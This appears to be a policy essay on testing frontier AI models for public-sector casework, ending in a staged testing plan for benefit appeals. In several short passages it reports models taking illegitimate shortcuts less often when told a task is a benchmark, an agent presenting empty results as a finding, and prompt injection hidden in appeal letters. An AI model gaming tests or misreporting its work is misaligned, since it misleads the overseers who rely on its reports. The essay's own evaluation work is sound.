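A face-matching system does one job, so a single test can measure its performance fairly well. But a council might use one frontier model to draft letters, sort emails and summarise care notes, and a good result on one of these tasks is weak evidence that the model will do the others well.

The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the output by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task. The percentages are shares of a grading checklist, not of usable work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch would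 have rejected or revised a person's work if it had scored 65%.

Another test ranked the models the other way round. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. It left out government work to cover the fields where the best models will matter most. Both rankings may be right about their own tasks, but neither shows which model a benefits agency should buy. The benchmarks also vary in quality. Of eight that Epoch reviewed in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

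### Ten weeks between versions

NPL filmed its participants in summer 2022 and reported on NeoFace the following spring. Frontier models change faster. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November. An agency that tested at NPL's pace could finish with results for a model several versions old. The newest version will often be better on average, but it could be worse at the agency's task or for one group of claimants. The agency's contract should therefore require the vendor to keep the tested version available for a fixed period and to give notice before withdrawing it.

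The version number alone does not identify what the agency is using. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with stricter safeguards on Fable against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. The software blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on a coding benchmark by about five points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Earlier in the summer, according to the same post, the safeguards had been passing some of Fable 5's hardest tasks to an older model. A benefit file that mentions an infection or a workplace chemical might conceivably trigger the biology safeguards. The agency should record which model answered each request and count refusals as failures.

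### Free text and long tasks

Testers of generated text must decide what counts as a serious error before they read any output. Grading the output with another model is much cheaper than paying people to read it, and the GOV.UK Chat team used a model alongside human experts. But Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A public body should first check an automated grader against human readers, and should not let a model grade its own output.

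Agents, models that carry out a task over many steps, are harder to test. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it completes the task correctly only 82% of the time. Mistakes can also spread from one step to the next. Hong and colleagues describe one of Epoch's tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty results as a finding about the models, and someone who read only the final report might have believed it.

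For an agent that updates benefit records, testers would need to check the finished records against the evidence and inspect a log of everything the agent did. They should run it on a copy of the database first. Once it is in use, the agent could propose changes for an official to approve until its performance justified less oversight.

### When a model recognises a test

Frontier models may behave differently in a test than in use, whereas traditional risk scores and face-matching software behave the same way in both, given the same inputs. Anthropic examines its models' internal activity during simulated scenarios and scores how much any recognition of a test seems to have influenced what the model did. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached the level at which that recognition was linked to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation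 awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives these figures and criticises the company for reporting neither how much the behaviour changed nor in which direction.

In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If the result holds more widely, tests that are recognizable as tests will make a model seem more trustworthy than it is.

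Summarising a file offers fewer shortcuts, though a model could still skim the later pages of a long one. A public body can guard against this with fairly little effort by testing on real files, using the exact instructions it will use later and nothing that marks them as a test. It can also run some files twice, once with an added line announcing a test, and compare the error rates. Shadow running is a further check because it uses ordinary new cases. If the model does noticeably worse on them than in the laboratory, the public body should not rely on the laboratory figure, whatever the cause.

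### What developers test

Developers test frontier models extensively before release, mostly for dangers that no council or police force could assess. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and the risk of the model acting against its developer's intentions. The company judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. It also tested for bias and effects on users' wellbeing, and the model's safety results were mixed compared with the previous version's.

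*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card for the next version, which covers similar ground. Some of the card's chapters are useful to a public body, such as those on honesty and on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model reads. An appellant could hide an instruction in a letter to describe the appeal as strong. But no chapter deals with casework, so a department would not learn from the card how often the model drops a decisive fact from a benefit file, or whether it does so more often for some claimants. OpenAI's tests had a similar focus. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company assessed the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the safeguards against abuse, and alignment and monitoring (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

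This division of labour is reasonable because the developer can't know what a benefits agency's files look like, and the agency can't judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. It becomes a problem only if the agency treats the developer's results as evidence about its own task.

### Whom the outside evaluators answer to

Developers have also begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish all its safety information and wants evaluators to share their evidence and conclusions instead. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories. Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.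 Public bodies could apply the same principle by keeping their testers independent of anyone who has promised savings from the tool.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They start by examining how models behave during training and inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice.

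Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms, which fall short of full independence. Transluce's staff get six weeks, and OpenAI approves who takes part and decides which access requests to grant. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control and will report what OpenAI refused.

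NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors, especially as nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. A month earlier, sources had told Reuters that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) adds that experts worry about companies choosing their own reviewers.

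Even so, these arrangements are an improvement. A year before, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) stated that the company reviewed and approved what outside testers published. In *Bridges*, South Wales Police got much less from its supplier, NEC, which would not disclose its training data. But the evaluators are assessing the model as a whole, so a favourable report from METR would not settle whether an agency can use the model for appeals.

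Governments also have testers, but these may depend on the developer's cooperation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. Two months later, the card for version 5.2 included a section on testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. A large government customer could make such testing a condition of buying.

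### How much testing to ask for

For low-stakes work, there is a good case for relying on the developer's testing. If an official uses a model to shorten a meeting note and reads the result, a mistake wastes a few minutes. No council could match the developer's testing, and requiring a formal trial for each such use would waste money and might push staff towards unapproved tools. Some simple tasks hardly need a trial any more. Epoch, for example, dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart first time.

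The weak point is the label "low-stakes", because the stakes depend on how a tool is used. Microsoft Copilot is ordinary office software, but West Midlands Police included a nonexistent football match from its output in advice on banning supporters. A public body can rely on the developer as long as the tool's output cannot feed into a decision about a person, and the public body has to enforce that limit.

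The opposite view is that every use needs its own test. The gap between Fable and Astra on Epoch's tasks supports this view, since a buyer who looked only at the index would have expected them to do about equally well. The asylum pilot also supports it, because specialists had to remove 9% of the summaries. A generally capable model may have a weakness that appears only with scanned handwriting or a particular kind of medical evidence. If an error can take away someone's income, a public body should have to show that it tested for such weaknesses.

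Taken literally, though, this would overwhelm a department with hundreds of uses, and nobody could say exactly where one use ends and another begins. It makes more sense to test uses together when they share the same kind of input, output and consequence. Summaries of disability appeals and housing benefit appeals would need separate tests if the evidence differs, but a change to a summary's layout would need only a quick check.

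Another objection is that long trials before launch don't suit software that changes every ten weeks. On this view, a public body should start with a few offices, monitor closely and expand if all goes well. Only live cases are fully representative, and rare errors seldom appear in a test of a few hundred. Delaying a good tool also deprives people of its benefits. In 2025 METR said of OpenAI's o3 model that "pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR has since tried assessing companies over a set period, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents inside four developers over one month.

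All of this is true, but monitoring works only if errors come to light. Errors were unlikely to be noticed in unrecorded police searches, or in the asylum policy search tool once experts had stopped testing it. A person who is wrongly refused a benefit may never learn that a summary left out their doctor's letter. Monitoring therefore requires reading cases as carefully as in a test before launch, but by then people have already been affected. Testing before launch should rule out common serious errors, and staged release should look for rare ones.

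### A plan for benefit appeals

Suppose an agency receives 4,000 appeals a month from people whose benefit claims it has refused. An official reads each file, which might run to 100 pages, and decides whether to change the refusal. The agency wants a model to first write a two-page summary of each file, and expects this to save 20 minutes per appeal. The figures in this plan are invented, apart from the statistics.

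The agency first defines a serious error as leaving out, inventing or reversing a fact that could change the outcome. It records the version of the model, the instructions, the safeguards and the software that turns scanned pages into text. Reviewers then check the notes that officials already write for themselves, to measure how often those contain serious errors. At 4,000 appeals a month, a limit of 1% would allow up to 40 faulty summaries. A model below that limit would be a clear improvement if 4% of the officials' notes contain a serious error, but the limit is too lax if only 0.5% do.

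In a first look, reviewers check summaries of 50 closed appeals, and the agency stops if two or more contain a serious error. If 9% of summaries had serious errors, the agency would stop about 95% of the time. The check would take perhaps two weeks of one reviewer's work.

In the laboratory test, reviewers read closed appeals in full and list the decisive facts before they see each summary. The agency compares four groups, defined by whether the appellant's first language is English and whether the main health condition is physical or mental. By the rule of three, if a group has about 300 files without a serious error, the agency can be 95% confident that the group's rate of serious errors is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. But an agency that demanded a perfect record would reject many good tools, as the last column shows.

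| Serious errors allowed per group | Files per group to show a rate below 1% | Files per group to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 0.1% passes the 1% test in all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30% |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 71% |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 90% |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 | 97% |

The agency has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it began with 300 files and added more whenever an error turned up, a bad tool would have several chances to pass. Allowing two errors seems a fair compromise and requires 2,520 files. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same allowance would require 25,200 files, more than six months' worth of appeals, so the agency leaves that to monitoring.

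If each file takes 90 minutes and a second reviewer rereads a tenth of them, ten reviewers would need about 12 weeks. By then the vendor may well have released a new version. The lists of decisive facts make the next test much faster, because a reviewer can check a new summary against the list and look up anything the list does not cover. At 15 minutes a file, retesting would take the same team less than two weeks. The agency should replace some of the files each time so that it does not choose a version just because it suits the old ones.

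Some groups, such as speakers of one minority language, will never supply 630 files. For these groups, the agency can compare pairs of files that differ in a single fact, though this measures only differences in treatment, not the error rate.

In the staff exercise, the agency plants a serious error in the summaries of 200 closed appeals, mixes them with sound ones and asks officials to decide them all. Suppose officials catch 150 of the errors, or 75%, with a margin of about six points, so they may miss as many as 31%. If fewer than 1% of real summaries contain a serious error, then at most about 12 of the 4,000 appeals each month would be decided with an uncaught one. The real number could be higher, since officials may read more carefully when they know it is an exercise.

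During **shadow running**, the model runs in the background on every new appeal for six weeks, and reviewers check 300 of its summaries at random. The agency stops if seven or more contain a serious error. The chance of that is about 1 in 30 if the true error rate is 1%, and about 4 in 5 if it is 3%. Since shadow running affects nobody's appeal, it can overlap with the laboratory test. It would also show how often the model refuses a file and how often a scan is unreadable.

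For the randomised comparison, the agency randomly chooses which new appeals officials decide with a summary. Specialists later decide the same appeals from the full file, without seeing the summary or the first decision. If officials currently get 10% wrong, the agency needs about 1,570 appeals in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise in the error rate of more than three percentage points, assuming the summaries make no difference. The tool passes only if the trial rules out such a rise. The more usual rule stops a tool only if it does significantly worse, so a smaller trial would make it easier to pass.

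A rise of three points would still be large, since it would affect 120 people a month. Ruling out a rise of one point would take about 14,000 appeals in each group, which together are all the appeals the agency receives in seven months. The comparison can therefore detect only large effects, including some that the earlier stages would miss, such as those caused by officials no longer reading the file. The laboratory test and the staff exercise are better at ruling out small effects. When specialists find a wrong decision, the agency should correct it, so that appellants in both groups benefit from taking part.

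The agency publishes its stopping rules before the first stage.

| Stage | Sample | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| First look | 50 closed appeals | Two or more summaries have serious errors |
| Laboratory test | 630 closed appeals per group | Three or more have serious errors in any group |
| Staff exercise | 200 planted errors | Officials miss more than 60 |
| Shadow running | 300 new appeals | Seven or more have serious errors |
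| Randomised comparison | 1,570 new appeals per group | A rise of more than three points in wrong decisions remains plausible |
| Routine use | 300 appeals a month | Seven or more have serious errors |

Someone outside the appeals department should have the power to stop the tool, and restarting it should require a new test. Otherwise managers could reverse the decision as soon as it became inconvenient, as police chiefs did in 2024.

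The whole plan would occupy ten reviewers for about six months and take roughly 9,400 hours. The tool would save about 1,300 hours a month, so it would take around seven months of use to recover the time spent on testing. An agency with a tenth as many appeals would need about six years to recover it, which is hard to justify. Smaller agencies with similar files could share one laboratory test, as the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police did with NPL, and each run its own staff exercise.

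Once the tool is in use, reviewers keep checking 300 summaries a month. If they find no serious errors in ten months, the agency will have its 3,000 cases and can say that the overall rate is probably below 0.1%, but it can't say the same for each group. If the agency moves to a new version of the model before then, the count starts again.
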